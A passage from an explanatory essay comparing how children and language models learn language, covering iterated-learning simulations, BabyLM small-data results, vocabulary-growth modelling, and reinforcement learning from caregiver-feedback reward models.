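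### What slows or prevents the loss

The most obvious remedy is more data. If every child in the example saw three descriptions from the same adult, the first adult's influence would be multiplied by 0.89 each generation. With ten descriptions, the factor is 0.998, and the influence takes about 320 generations to halve, or 8,000 years at 25 years a generation. The long-run share is still 0.7, but few languages would last long enough to reach it.

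The outcome also changes if learners always choose the likeliest language instead of picking at random. In the example, one description is enough to outweigh the prior, so each child adopts the language that fits it. The first adult's influence shrinks by a factor of 0.8, and the long-run share of sequencing is 50 per cent, so the prior has no effect. The prior does matter if half the descriptions concern events that both languages describe in the same way, such as a cat sitting still. A child who sees one of these can rely only on the prior and always chooses sequencing. Its long-run share rises to 92 per cent, and would be the same for any prior between 0.5 and 0.9. A slight preference in each learner can therefore become a near-universal feature of a language.

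Griffiths and Kalish found a similar contrast in a simulation with 260 possible languages, only four of which built their sentences from meaningful parts. Learners who picked at random used those four in proportion to their prior probability. When the four had a combined prior probability of one half, learners who chose the most likely language after a single observation used only those four. Researchers don't know whether children are closer to picking at random or to choosing the most likely language, so the result can't show how strong children's biases must be.

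Selection can favour a language that learners would otherwise abandon. In the original example, where each child sees one description, the long-run share of sequencing falls from 70 to 46 per cent if each user of the layering language teaches twice as many children as each user of the sequencing language. Selection can also preserve information about a community's starting point. If each child sees three descriptions, and the number of children an adult teaches is proportional to the number of people who share that adult's language, a large population settles at either about 97 per cent sequencing or about 91 per cent layering, depending on how common each language was at the start.

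Writing preserves information because later learners can skip the people in between. If the first adult left a record, and a child a thousand years later learned from it instead of from a parent, that child could get the same 0.29 bits as the first learner. A static corpus therefore has an advantage over a chain of people, provided that someone can still read it and that it contains the relevant information.

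### Chains in the laboratory

Researchers can run such chains in a laboratory by giving each participant's answers to the next participant as training data. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated learning*, tested the prediction that these chains come to reflect the learners' biases. Participants learned how one quantity depended on another. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which applies the same theory to language models trained on one another's output, reports that the chains reached a straight line in which both quantities rise together within one to four generations, whatever relationship the first participant saw. Real languages don't collapse so quickly, but children receive far more evidence about their language than these participants did about the relationship.

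*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* also describes a 2015 study by Kirby and colleagues in which chains of learners passed on an artificial language. When the learners only had to pass it on, the languages became degenerate, meaning they were easy to learn but failed to distinguish many meanings. When the learners also had to communicate, the languages kept those distinctions and developed words made from reusable parts. This is good evidence that interaction can contribute something that learning alone does not. Other laboratory languages have come to reflect the structure of the objects people were describing, so that structure is another source of information besides the learners' biases.

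Machines can take part in such chains too. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes how 300 generations of ten small neural networks learned words like "all" and "most". In human languages, these words are usually monotone. For example, if "most children are signing" is true, it stays true when more children join in, whereas "an even number of children are signing" may not. Individual networks were biased towards monotone meanings, and chains that began with random meanings magnified this bias. Pairs of language models also gradually made an artificial language more structured as they used it to communicate, according to *Searching for Structure* (2024).

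If a chain converges to the learners' prior, it can also be used to measure that prior, and *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) does this with language models. The method depends on the model choosing answers at random, with probabilities that match its beliefs. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines whether models do this or choose deterministically, in which case the chain may not converge to the prior.

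### A tighter limit on old information

The upper limit in the opening section applies to one childhood. Over several generations, the data-processing inequality applies at every link, so without records or other routes around the chain, a learner can't have more information about the original culture than the weakest link transmitted. With learners like those in the example, less than that remains, because every link loses some information. The limit applies only to information about the original culture. Each generation can still learn its parents' language well, and can add to it, as the Nicaraguan children did.

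How long a word or custom lasts therefore depends on how much evidence each child gets about it. Children hear common words thousands of times, so those words can last for many centuries. A child may come across a rule about how to behave at a funeral only twice. If such a rule has lasted for centuries, it is probably because it suits people's biases, because it benefits the groups that keep it, or because people teach it explicitly or write it down. Griffiths and Kalish expect legends, religious concepts and social norms to adapt to people's biases in the same way as languages.

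A norm that suits children's biases may persist with very little transmission, because each generation largely reconstructs it. This could be a problem for a machine with different biases. Suppose a child gives a norm a prior probability of 0.9 and a machine gives it 0.1, and that each example is nine times as likely if the norm holds as if it doesn't. After one example, the child's probability is about 0.99 and the machine's is 0.5. The machine needs three examples to be as confident as the child is after one. A large corpus can easily supply two more examples of a norm that people often write about, but it may contain no examples of a norm that children learn so easily that nobody thinks to write it down.

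## Language models trained on as many words as a child hears

A learner whose expectations don't fit a language can make up for it with more examples. Frank notes that researchers routinely train even open-source language models on trillions of words. A child hears at most 40 million words by the age of three, and one trillion is 25,000 times that number.

A language model trained on trillions of words can write computer programs and answer questions about tax law, which no three-year-old can do. So the gap between its data and a child's may not show that children get something from other people that text lacks. A fairer comparison is to train a model on roughly as many words as a child hears and test how much of the language it learns.

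### The BabyLM challenge

In BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on about as many words as a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) limits the two main tracks to 10 million and 100 million words. Entrants can use the organisers' text or assemble their own. In 2025, the organisers' 100 million words included 29 million of child-directed speech, according to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). The rest came from children's stories, film subtitles, adult conversations and a simplified Wikipedia.

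A model usually trains on the same text several times. The organisers now limit this to about ten passes, because they consider dozens or hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child. Ten passes is still more repetition than a child gets, since a child hears each conversation once.

The main test of grammar is a minimal-pair test, which checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. For example, "the dogs bark" should be more probable than "the dogs barks". The standard collection, BLiMP, has 67,000 such pairs, and guessing scores 50 per cent. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compared the best results from several years.

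| Learner | Words of text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Adults | – | About 90% |

GPT-2 is an older design that predicts each word from the words before it. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, also learns to fill in missing words using the words on both sides. Its developers added other text to the organisers' corpus, so only about a tenth of its training text was child-directed speech. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that by age five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do. GPT-BERT scored slightly lower than adults after training on twice as many words, with repeated passes through them.

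That gap is much smaller than the one between millions and trillions of words. Charpentier and colleagues report that some models trained on 100 million words even match a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP. BLiMP is therefore a poor measure of what the large model gained from its extra text.

Small models do worse on constructions that linguists consider hard to learn from what children hear. To turn "the dog that can swim is barking" into a question, a speaker has to move "is", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front. A learner who moved the first auxiliary verb instead would get "can the dog that swim is barking?" In one study reviewed by Bazin and colleagues, models trained on 9.6 million words of conversations with children did not reliably follow the correct rule. In another, GPT-2 models scored barely above chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million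 words helped no more than training on 10 million. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models have neither refuted nor confirmed the view that children need innate knowledge of grammar.

The latest complete results are from 2025, when teams submitted 32 models. In the 100-million-word track, no published entry matched the best version of GPT-BERT on the language tasks. The 2026 competition has only interim scores so far. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in the new multilingual track was 80.75 per cent in early May. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) compares three models trained on 10 million words, which scored between 65 and 72 per cent on BLiMP. On EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge, all three scored within a percentage point of the 50 per cent that guessing would give.

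Small models also have trouble with pragmatics, or what people mean beyond their literal words. Charpentier and colleagues describe a study by Askari and colleagues that tested whether models can detect when someone breaks Gricean maxims, the unwritten rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer to a question. Models trained on more text did better, but those trained on 100 million words still fell well short of children.

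### Whether speech to children is better training text

If adults adapt their speech to children in ways that make grammar easier to learn, that speech might also be better for training models, but the evidence is mixed. Bazin and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-2 models scored the same on BLiMP whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. In another, GPT-2 models learned more grammar from a corpus designed to resemble children's input than from Wikipedia.

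Different kinds of training text improve different skills. *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) reports that child-directed speech improved judgements of grammar in models trained on one language, while Wikipedia was better for tasks that depend on meaning. *Different Corpora, Different Skills* (2026) compares BabyLM's mixture with the same amount of text from Britannica, an encyclopaedia. With 10 million words, models trained on the mixture scored 7 to 8 percentage points higher on BLiMP, a test of grammar. Models trained on Britannica scored 17 to 22 points higher on a test of tracking which objects are in which boxes.

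A transcript leaves out much of what makes speech to a child special, because it usually records the words but not the speaker's gaze, tone of voice or timing. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children may be sensitive to something in their input that language models can't detect, such as whether the speaker is their caregiver. The Mandarin experiment somewhat supports this idea, because the infants learned only from a live speaker. It is also possible that ordinary adult text is as informative about grammar as speech to children, and that children and models learn in different ways.

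### Frank's accelerating accumulator

Frank compared how fast children and language models learn words as they get more input. The parents' reports on 1,841 children, mentioned earlier, are checklists of the words each child says. They come from three collections in American English, one in Norwegian and one in Japanese. Each child had at least three checklists, so Frank could track how each child's vocabulary grew.

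The analysis treats each word as a bucket that fills as the child hears the word. The child learns the word when the bucket is full. In mathematical form, if P is the probability that a child says a particular word, then

log(P / (1 − P)) = ξ + κ · log(t/18) + log(H) − δ.

Here t is the child's age in months, ξ is how efficiently that child learns, δ is how hard the word is, and H is the number of waking hours in a month, treated as a constant. P/(1 − P) is the odds that the child says the word. These odds are proportional to t raised to the power κ, so κ determines how quickly they grow with age.

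Suppose a child has a 10 per cent chance of saying "accordion" at 18 months, or odds of 1 to 9. By 24 months, the child is a third older and, if the amount per month stays the same, has heard a third more speech. The odds are then multiplied by (24/18) to the power κ.

| Exponent κ | Odds multiplied by | Chance of saying the word at 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 13% |
| 10.6 | 21 | 70% |
| 13.3 | 46 | 84% |

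With an exponent of 1, every drop is the same size, and a third more speech raises the odds by a third. The average exponents for the five groups of children were between 10.6 and 13.3. On Frank's interpretation, drops get bigger as children get older, so a month of listening at 24 months would add 16 to 34 times as much as a month at 18 months.

Frank checked whether older children hear more speech. In recordings from four other studies, the amount of speech children heard per hour did not change appreciably between 8 and 36 months. A version of the model with the exponent fixed at 1 fitted much worse. In that version, children learn the checklist words at ages ranging from 5 months to 21 years, compared with 14 to 35 months in the accelerating version.

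Frank trained 180 GPT-2 models on conversations with children, ten on each of 18 amounts of text. The amounts ranged from half a million words to 24 million, about as many as a three-year-old has heard. For each word, he measured surprisal, which is high when a model gives the word a low probability where it occurs. He then calculated how steeply surprisal fell as the amount of text increased. This gave exponents of about 1, as did measurements taken during the training of a single model.

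Frank also compared how much of the remaining error each learner removes with more data. For language models, the average error L depends on the amount of text D roughly as

L = E + B / D^β,

where E is the error that no amount of text can remove, and B and β are constants. Frank estimated β at 0.32 for these models. Each doubling of the text therefore removes about a fifth of the avoidable error that remains, because 2 to the power −0.32 is 0.80. On a similar measure, children removed a growing share as they got older, though part of that growth can come from the shape of the curve fitted to their vocabularies.

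### What the exponent does and does not establish

A large exponent doesn't by itself prove that later experience counts for more. Suppose a bucket takes 50 equal drops to fill, and they arrive at random but at a constant average rate. If the bucket has a 10 per cent chance of being full at 18 months, it has a 76 per cent chance at 24 months. This rise is as steep as the children's growth, although every drop is the same size. The exponent of 1 represents equal drops only if the link between hearing a word and saying it is much noisier than this.

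Frank also estimates that children hear later-learned words fewer times before they first say them. This is more direct evidence that children become more efficient at learning words, but it may partly reflect which words are on the checklist. Most toddlers wouldn't know a rare word that takes thousands of hearings to learn, so it would be unlikely to be on a checklist for toddlers.

The comparison with GPT-2 has a similar weakness. It measures whether a child says a word, but it measures GPT-2's learning by surprisal, which falls gradually. The yes-or-no measure can change more abruptly even if the child and the model learn at the same rate. Frank fitted the same type of curve to both sets of data, and the children's exponents were still far higher, but fitting the same type of curve doesn't remove the difference between the two measures.

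The vocabulary data also come from parents' reports, which reflect growth in a child's general ability to talk as well as in the number of words they know. A child may understand "accordion" for months before they can pronounce it. The study is a preprint, and Frank says researchers still need to test the explanation with direct measures of vocabulary. Children's vocabularies clearly grow much faster than the total amount of speech they have heard, but it is less certain whether they learn more from each word, or how much more.

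### Models trained on the speech in one family

Another approach is to train models on what individual children hear. Portside reported on an early example, a model trained on one baby's recordings. In 2024, Qin and colleagues trained models on the speech around each of three children, but the children were hard to compare because the recordings came from very different studies.

*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) used recordings from 20 English-speaking families. Children aged 6 months to 3 years wore cameras at home, and software transcribed what they and the people around them said. The researchers trained separate models on each family's transcripts, and others on combined transcripts from several families. The families' transcripts ranged from about 1,000 to 725,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and totaled 2.8 million.

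The models' grammar improved with more text. On a minimal-pair test that uses only simple words, GPT-2 models trained on a single family averaged 55 per cent. The largest family's model scored 58 per cent, and a model trained on all 20 families scored 67 per cent. On EWoK, the test of everyday knowledge, every model stayed at about 50 per cent. Mixing families without increasing the total amount of text had little consistent effect on scores.

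These models were trained on much less speech than a child hears. Frank estimates that a child hears an average of about 560,000 words a month from adults. At that rate, even the largest family's transcript contains little more than a month of speech, and all 20 together contain about five months. We therefore can't tell from the low scores what a model would learn from everything one child hears in three years.

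To find out what more text would add, Feng and colleagues also trained models on up to 200 million words of invented conversations between children and caregivers, written by the large language model GPT-4. Scores rose steadily on all four tests in the study, including EWoK. These conversations may be richer than real family talk, and they may also pass on some of what GPT-4 learned from far more text than any family could produce.

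Models trained on similar amounts of text from different families could differ by several points. Feng and colleagues examined 175 features of the transcripts to explain the differences. The best predictors of the scores included how well one word predicts the next and the number of exchanges between child and caregiver. Longer transcripts contain more exchanges, so that number may partly reflect length rather than a benefit of training on conversation. With 175 features and only 25 sets of text, some features would also match the scores by chance.

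Finally, the researchers tested whether the models' probabilities could predict the age at which children learn particular words. None of the models did better than a count of how often each word occurs.

### From the data gap to social interaction

Children differ from language models in many ways besides having people respond to them. Children can see and touch what people are talking about, and they begin with brains shaped by evolution. Frank points out that their brains also mature, while a language model's architecture stays the same. Any of these differences could help explain why children need fewer words.

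Another candidate is learning to learn, in which children use the language they already know to learn more. This ability could grow out of conversation, but also out of overheard speech or ordinary experience with objects. Frank mentions richer interaction with caregivers only as a possibility that researchers should explore.

Interaction would also have to change with age to explain acceleration. If a parent's replies made every hour of speech twice as useful from birth, the child would have a higher ξ but the same κ. Replies could raise κ if they became more useful as the child grew, for example because a two-year-old can ask what something is called and a one-year-old cannot. Frank is more sceptical of a simpler version of this idea, in which parents keep adjusting their language to the child's level. He cites studies which found that parents do not typically adjust it very closely, and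 others in which models learned no better when trained on simpler text first.

Differences between cultures also make it hard to infer how much children need speech addressed to them. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that such speech matters for children learning English and that overheard speech has little effect. They also cite a study of the Tsimane, a forager-farmer population whose children hear very little speech addressed to them. If those children learn their language as reliably as others do, extensive conversation with adults can't be essential for learning its grammar, though it may still speed up learning. The Tsimane children could also be getting responses from other children, or nonverbal responses.

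Experiments that add interaction to a model's training test the idea more directly. In 2025, BabyLM had a separate track in which a larger model could respond to what the smaller one wrote. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that training with this interaction was not yet as effective as training on ordinary text. In *CLASS-IT* (2025), Capone, Bondielli and Lenci gave small models extra training on conversations and question-and-answer pairs, and found small gains that varied by task. But a model trained to produce the next line of a recorded conversation doesn't get a reply that depends on what it wrote.

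More text may also give a model some abilities that small models lack. Large language models can often pick up a new pattern from a few examples in a prompt, an ability called in-context learning. It resembles a child's ability to learn a word after hearing it a few times. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits needed for in-context learning develop only after a model has processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, dozens of times more than a three-year-old has heard. If so, a model can become a fast learner by training on a static corpus, but it needs far more language than a child does. Frank suggests that training models specifically to learn from few examples could also produce this ability.

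The small models seem to struggle with grammar because they have difficulty extracting the right information from their training text. The text is unlikely to contain too little information, since Mollica and Piantadosi's upper bound for English syntax is about 1,400 bits and 100 million words contain hundreds of millions of bits. For conversational rules and everyday knowledge, scores rose as the models got more text, so too little text explains their failures at least as well as the lack of someone to talk to.

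It is harder to judge from these results whether a model has learned norms and values. EWoK includes some questions about social situations, but they test whether a model can tell a plausible event from an implausible one. A model could pass such a test by learning, for example, that a child who takes a joke too far is likely to upset a friend, without acquiring any tendency to avoid upsetting people.

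## Language models trained on parents' reactions

A model that learns by predicting text gets many examples of correct sentences, but no labels showing which other sentences would be wrong. Children have a similar problem. A child who has never heard anyone say "need some milk" can't tell from that alone whether the phrase is ungrammatical or just hasn't come up. Linguists use the term "negative evidence" for information that a sentence is wrong, and they have argued for decades over whether children get enough of it to matter.

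Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported in 1970 that parents rarely correct grammar outright. They may ask "what?", say "okay", reuse the child's phrasing or move on. *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback* (Fourtassi, 2026) gives the example of a child who says "Need some milk", hears "Hm?" and tries again with "I need some milk". The "Hm?" doesn't show the child which word was missing, or even that grammar was the problem. The parent might have said the same thing because the child mumbled or the room was noisy. But if parents say "Hm?" more often after ungrammatical sentences than after grammatical ones, it carries some information about grammar.

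*Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors* (Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi, 2023) reports that, in a large collection of transcribed conversations, caregivers were more likely to ask for clarification after an ungrammatical utterance and more likely to acknowledge a grammatical one. Children's sentences also became more grammatical immediately after a request for clarification. Some of that improvement might happen anyway, because a child who has just made a mistake has more room to improve than to get worse.

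*Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* argues the opposite, that children do not have access to negative evidence. It says that no child systematically gets negative feedback for constructions the language lacks, and that caregivers' corrections often concern pronunciation or meaning. Both sides can be right about the facts, because they disagree mainly about whether a weak statistical tendency in parents' reactions helps a child learn language.

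### The information in one reaction

A small calculation shows how weak the tendency could be. Suppose, with invented rates, that half of a child's utterances are grammatical, and that a parent asks for clarification after 12 per cent of the ungrammatical ones and 8 per cent of the grammatical ones. Before the parent reacts, the uncertainty about whether an utterance is grammatical is 1 bit. A request raises the probability that it was ungrammatical from 50 to 60 per cent, which leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty. The lack of a request lowers the probability to 49 per cent and leaves 0.9996 bits. Requests follow one utterance in ten, so the average reaction carries

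I = 1 − (0.1 × 0.971 + 0.9 × 0.9996) ≈ 0.003 bits.

The schoolmate's smile in the opening section carried more than 150 times as much information about whether the teasing was friendly.

A child could make up for this by combining many reactions. A child who used one construction 600 times and counted the requests could tell with about 95 per cent accuracy whether the construction was grammatical. This assumes that the child remembers the reactions, recognises all 600 sentences as examples of the same construction, and knows what rates to expect. Every sentence also contains several constructions, so the child must work out which part of the sentence caused the reaction. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it is harder for a child than the calculation suggests.

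Parents' replies can also contain more than a yes or a no. A parent who answers "Need some milk" with "You need some milk?" has supplied the missing subject. This kind of reply, called a reformulation, hints that the sentence needed fixing and gives information about how to fix it.

### Turning transcripts into a reward

Nobody could ethically give some children only clarification requests and others only praise for several years, so *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations* (Nikolaus and Fourtassi, 2026) uses language models as the learners. It trains models on speech addressed to children, then trains them further with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's output and adjusts the model to make high-scoring output more likely. The scores came from a reward model trained on real conversations to predict which utterances caregivers tend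 to query. The models trained this way produced more grammatical sentences than models trained only on text, but did no better on minimal-pair tests.

Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, extended the method to four kinds of reaction. Their learner was a small version of GPT-2 with two layers and a vocabulary of at most 5,000 words. They trained it on 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children, using only the caregivers' speech.

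Next, they scored how caregivers in CHILDES had reacted to each thing a child said. For communicative feedback, acknowledgements such as "yeah" counted in an utterance's favour, and requests for clarification such as "huh?" counted against it. Semantic contingency was how close the reply was in meaning to the child's utterance. For affective feedback, software that classifies emotions scored how much warmth, approval and support the words of the reply expressed.

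The fourth kind, structural alignment, was how much of the child's sentence structure the caregiver reused. Software labelled each word as a noun, verb and so on, then compared the pairs of neighbouring labels in the two utterances. If a child says "the dog barks" and the parent replies "a cat sleeps too", the child's pairs are article–noun and noun–verb. The parent's reply contains both and one more, so the score is 2/3. The measure is so strict that Liu and colleagues' example of alignment, a parent who answers "I eat" with "Mommy eats too", would score zero, because "I" is a pronoun and "Mommy" is a noun.

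For each kind of reaction, the researchers then trained a reward model to predict the score from the child's utterance alone, and used these models to train the learner. The learner completed sentences from their first one or two words, the reward model scored each result, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusted the learner's weights. Sentences shorter than three words, or still unfinished after 20, scored −1. The researchers also penalised the learner for moving too far from the language it had learned from text. A full run could last 6,000 rounds of 1,024 utterances. That is about 6 million utterances, as many as a child would produce in 23 years of speaking to a parent once a minute for 12 hours a day.

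The reward model also gives a much less noisy signal than a parent does. Because the researchers trained it to minimise squared error, its best prediction for any utterance is the average reaction to utterances like it. In the invented example, a perfect reward model would output 12 per cent for every ungrammatical sentence and 8 per cent for every grammatical one. Its output would carry the full 1 bit about whether the sentence was grammatical, about 300 times as much as one real reaction. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the additional information comes from the many other conversations in the transcripts. Real reward models are much less accurate, but they still remove much of the chance variation that a child faces. The experiment can therefore show that parents' reactions contain useful information about grammar, but not that a child could extract it from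 one family's reactions.

### Which reactions made sentences more grammatical

Liu and colleagues had each model generate up to 10,000 utterances and scored them with an automatic classifier. *Automatic Annotation of Grammaticality in Child-Caregiver Conversations* (2024) describes building the classifier from more than 4,000 hand-labelled utterances, and reports that the best versions agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The table gives the estimated change in the probability that an utterance is grammatical, compared with a model trained only on text. The estimates adjust for utterance length and made-up words.

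| Reaction used as the reward | Change after 1 million words of text | Change after 10 million words of text |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +0.077 | +0.060 |
| Clarification requests | +0.050 | +0.031 |
| Acknowledgements | +0.017 (not significant) | +0.017 (not significant) |
| Affective feedback | −0.038 | −0.031 |
| Semantic contingency | −0.092 | −0.061 |

A change of +0.077 means about 77 more grammatical utterances in every thousand. A second measure, based on grammar-correction software, showed largely the same pattern. Training on both kinds of communicative feedback together raised the probability by 0.033 at 1 million words. At 10 million words the gain was 0.024, just short of statistical significance. Models trained on only 100,000 words gave erratic results and often produced words that don't exist.

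Liu and colleagues argue that structural alignment succeeds because adults speak grammatically. A parent is more likely to reuse the structure of a child's sentence in a reply if the sentence is well formed. The structure of the reply therefore provides evidence about the child's sentence, even if the parent doesn't intend to teach. An earlier study of recorded conversations had found that children whose caregivers reused their sentence structures more often later scored higher on a measure of grammar. That study showed only a correlation, whereas Liu and colleagues changed the reward and observed the effect on the learner.

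Part of the gain may come just from models favouring a few common, safe sentence structures. The sample sentences from models trained on alignment include "he is a turtle", "i am a monkey" and "so that is a duck". Parents use this pattern constantly, so a reward for matching their structures may push a model towards it. Adjusting for utterance length doesn't rule this out. The measure also cannot directly detect errors like the one in another sample, "we are a good boy". That sentence has the same sequence of word classes as "you are a good boy", so a parent's reply would get the same alignment score after either.

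The harm from semantic contingency is easier to understand. Liu and colleagues expected parents to stay on topic more often after well-formed sentences, because parents would be more likely to understand them. But a parent who turns "he a lion" into "yes, he is a lion" also stays close to the child's meaning. If parents do this often, the reward model learns to give high scores to sentences with mistakes. A model trained with this reward did produce the sentence "he a lion". It had received only a number, not the parent's reply, in which a child could notice the added "is".

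The same two rewards also changed other features of the models' language. Semantic contingency increased the proportion of content words, such as nouns and verbs, and produced a more varied vocabulary than the other kinds of feedback. Affective feedback made utterances longer, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Liu and colleagues suggest that affective feedback might encourage children to vocalise more and so help with the sounds of speech, as timely replies to babbling do. They also cite earlier work suggesting that warmth may matter more for social understanding than for language. Warmth would then be more relevant to how children learn norms and values, but this experiment measured only language.

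### No improvement on minimal-pair tests

None of the parents' reactions reliably improved scores on BLiMP or on Zorro, a similar test that uses words from conversations with children. Nikolaus and Fourtassi had found the same for clarification requests. An idealised reward, which directly penalised ungrammatical sentences, improved both the test scores and the models' own sentences. But Liu and colleagues had trained that reward on the datasets behind BLiMP and Zorro, and they present it only as an upper limit. Its success shows that reinforcement can raise the scores when the reward contains the right information.

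A model can produce more grammatical sentences without knowing more grammar. A person learning French might make fewer mistakes by avoiding the subjunctive, but would do no better on a test of it. Liu and colleagues take this possibility seriously because minimal-pair tests use sentences unlike those that the rewards acted on. Judged by these tests, the parents' reactions did not lead to any general grammatical learning.

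But the tests may also measure the wrong things. Fourtassi reports that at least 40 per cent of children's grammatical errors involve leaving out a required element, like the "I" in "need some milk". BLiMP and Zorro don't concentrate on errors of this kind, so a model could stop making the most common childhood mistake without scoring higher. Liu and colleagues want to build new tests from the errors that children and models actually make. If models trained on parents' reactions improved on those tests, and the test sentences were unlike any the models had produced in training, that would be much better evidence that they had learned grammar.

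The experiment also covers only one type of small model and reactions that caregivers put into words. A child can see a puzzled face, which provides more information but also more possible reasons for the reaction, such as that the child used the wrong word for what is on the table.

### Language models as teachers

A different approach is to replace the parent with a large language model that can respond to whatever the small one produces. Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, had a GPT-2 model write stories from a fixed opening about a faraway land. A larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, gave each story between 0 and 3 points for readability, for coherence and for creativity. Apart from a penalty for straying too far from the original model, the reward was

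R = (s/9 + 0.4 · L/100) / 1.4,

where s is the sum of the three scores and L is the length of the story in tokens, up to 100. Length therefore accounts for up to two-sevenths of the reward. The researchers started from versions of the student that had read between 20 million and 900 million words, counting repeated passes, and each version wrote 331,200 stories.

After the feedback, a student that had read 90 million words scored higher than one that had read 500 million words and received no feedback. Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that 1 million words of interaction improved storytelling as much as 410 million more words of text. But the million words come to three per story, so the figure seems to include only the teacher's three scores, not the stories the student wrote or the enormous amount of text the teacher had learned from. The same teacher provided both the rewards and the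 final scores, so the comparison shows that the student learned to write what this teacher rates highly. The student that had read only 20 million words learned to write longer stories, but they still scored almost nothing.

Independent tests showed smaller effects. The score of the student model trained on 900 million words rose from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent on a test of tracking objects as a text describes them being moved. This improvement is plausible because coherent stories require such tracking. Scores on most other tests, including BLiMP, hardly changed, and scores on a group of tasks that need extra training fell by 0.7 percentage points.

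A story's total score has ten possible values, from 0 to 9, so it carries at most log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, of information. That is about a thousand times as much as the parent's reaction in the invented example. A teacher that shows the student a better answer can provide even more. Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, with a model trained on 100 million words, as in the BabyLM competition. When they asked the model what it likes to do in summer, it replied "What's the matter?" and went on to talk about getting angry.

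In Salhan and colleagues' method, a small model continues a conversation and a large teacher model rewrites the reply to make it more coherent and less repetitive. Further training on these pairs of replies makes the small model favour the rewritten version. This resembles a parent's reformulation, except that the small model also receives an explicit signal that the new version is better. Salhan and colleagues report that the small model's replies became more grammatical and coherent, but staying relevant over several turns remained difficult. Adjusting the teacher's language to the small model's level added little. In preliminary experiments, models trained on fewer than 100 million words often repeated themselves or became incoherent, and did not improve consistently.

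Other attempts were less successful. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) rewarded a model for communicating successfully. Realistic limits on communication changed how the model spoke in interpretable ways, but its scores on language tests did not improve. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither dialogue as training text nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development is sufficient.

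In several of these studies, the model needed to train on a lot of text before feedback helped. Reinforcement can only strengthen something the model already produces occasionally, so a model that never writes a coherent sentence can't be rewarded for one. The amount of text needed ranged from about 1 million words for simple sentences to tens of millions or more for stories and conversations.

A language model may also be a poor substitute for a parent. Fourtassi's *Publications* page summarises a study in which Liu and Fourtassi asked large models to imitate conversations between children and caregivers. The models matched individual words and sentences fairly well, but they exaggerated alignment and were less varied than people. If a teacher reuses the learner's structure whatever the learner says, the reuse doesn't indicate whether the sentence was grammatical. So the reaction that helped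 most when it came from real parents might help little when it comes from a model.

### A signal that was already in the transcripts

No parent ever responded to the language models that Liu and colleagues trained. Both the training text and the reward models came from CHILDES, a static corpus, so the information that made the language models' sentences more grammatical was already in the corpus, in the relation between what children said and how adults answered. That information improved the language models' sentences only when a reward model applied it to sentences they had produced themselves.

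This leaves open whether a model could have learned the same thing by reading, because the text-only models had seen none of the children's utterances and so couldn't learn which ones parents query. A model that read both sides of the conversations might learn that "Hm?" sometimes follows "need some milk". But it would also learn to say "need some milk", because predicting a transcript means imitating the child's mistakes as well as the parent's sentences. Knowing how parents react is not enough to change what a model says. The reward connects the parents' reactions to the model's own speech, and a model may need something similar to follow a norm that it can only describe.

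Reward models can also partly compensate for reactions missing from a record by estimating them from reactions to similar utterances. These estimates are likely to be most accurate for sentences like those of the children in CHILDES, and less accurate for a learner that makes unusual mistakes.

Parents also change how they respond as a child improves. In *Pragmatic Modelling in Language Learning*, Bala, Heim and colleagues found that caregivers' feedback on children's questions and answers, such as affirming or rephrasing them, changed in frequency and complexity as the children developed. The reward models that Liu and colleagues used stayed the same throughout training, so a sentence that scored high at the start got the same score 6,000 rounds later.

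## Recordings of interaction compared with taking part

Old transcripts of parents and children turned out to contain useful information about grammar, so a fuller recording might contain everything else that children learn from other people. By the data-processing inequality, a recording of everything a child sensed from birth would contain all the information the child's mind holds about its culture, except what came from the genome. This is a serious objection to the claim that no static corpus contains what a child learns.

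A recording shows how people responded to what one child did, but a machine that learned from it would do things that child never did. Suppose a child could do any of ten things at each of six turns in a conversation. That makes a million possible sequences, and the recording shows how people responded to one of them. Recordings of other children would help, because people tend to respond to similar acts in similar ways. But more recordings would not solve a second problem. Children act on what they know, and a machine that copies their acts without sharing their knowledge can draw false conclusions from its own behaviour.

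### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with a puzzle about two boxes. One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't show what the expert knew.

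The model can predict what happens to the expert. Before the expert chooses, it gives each box a probability of one half. If the expert opens box 1, the model works out where the prize must be:

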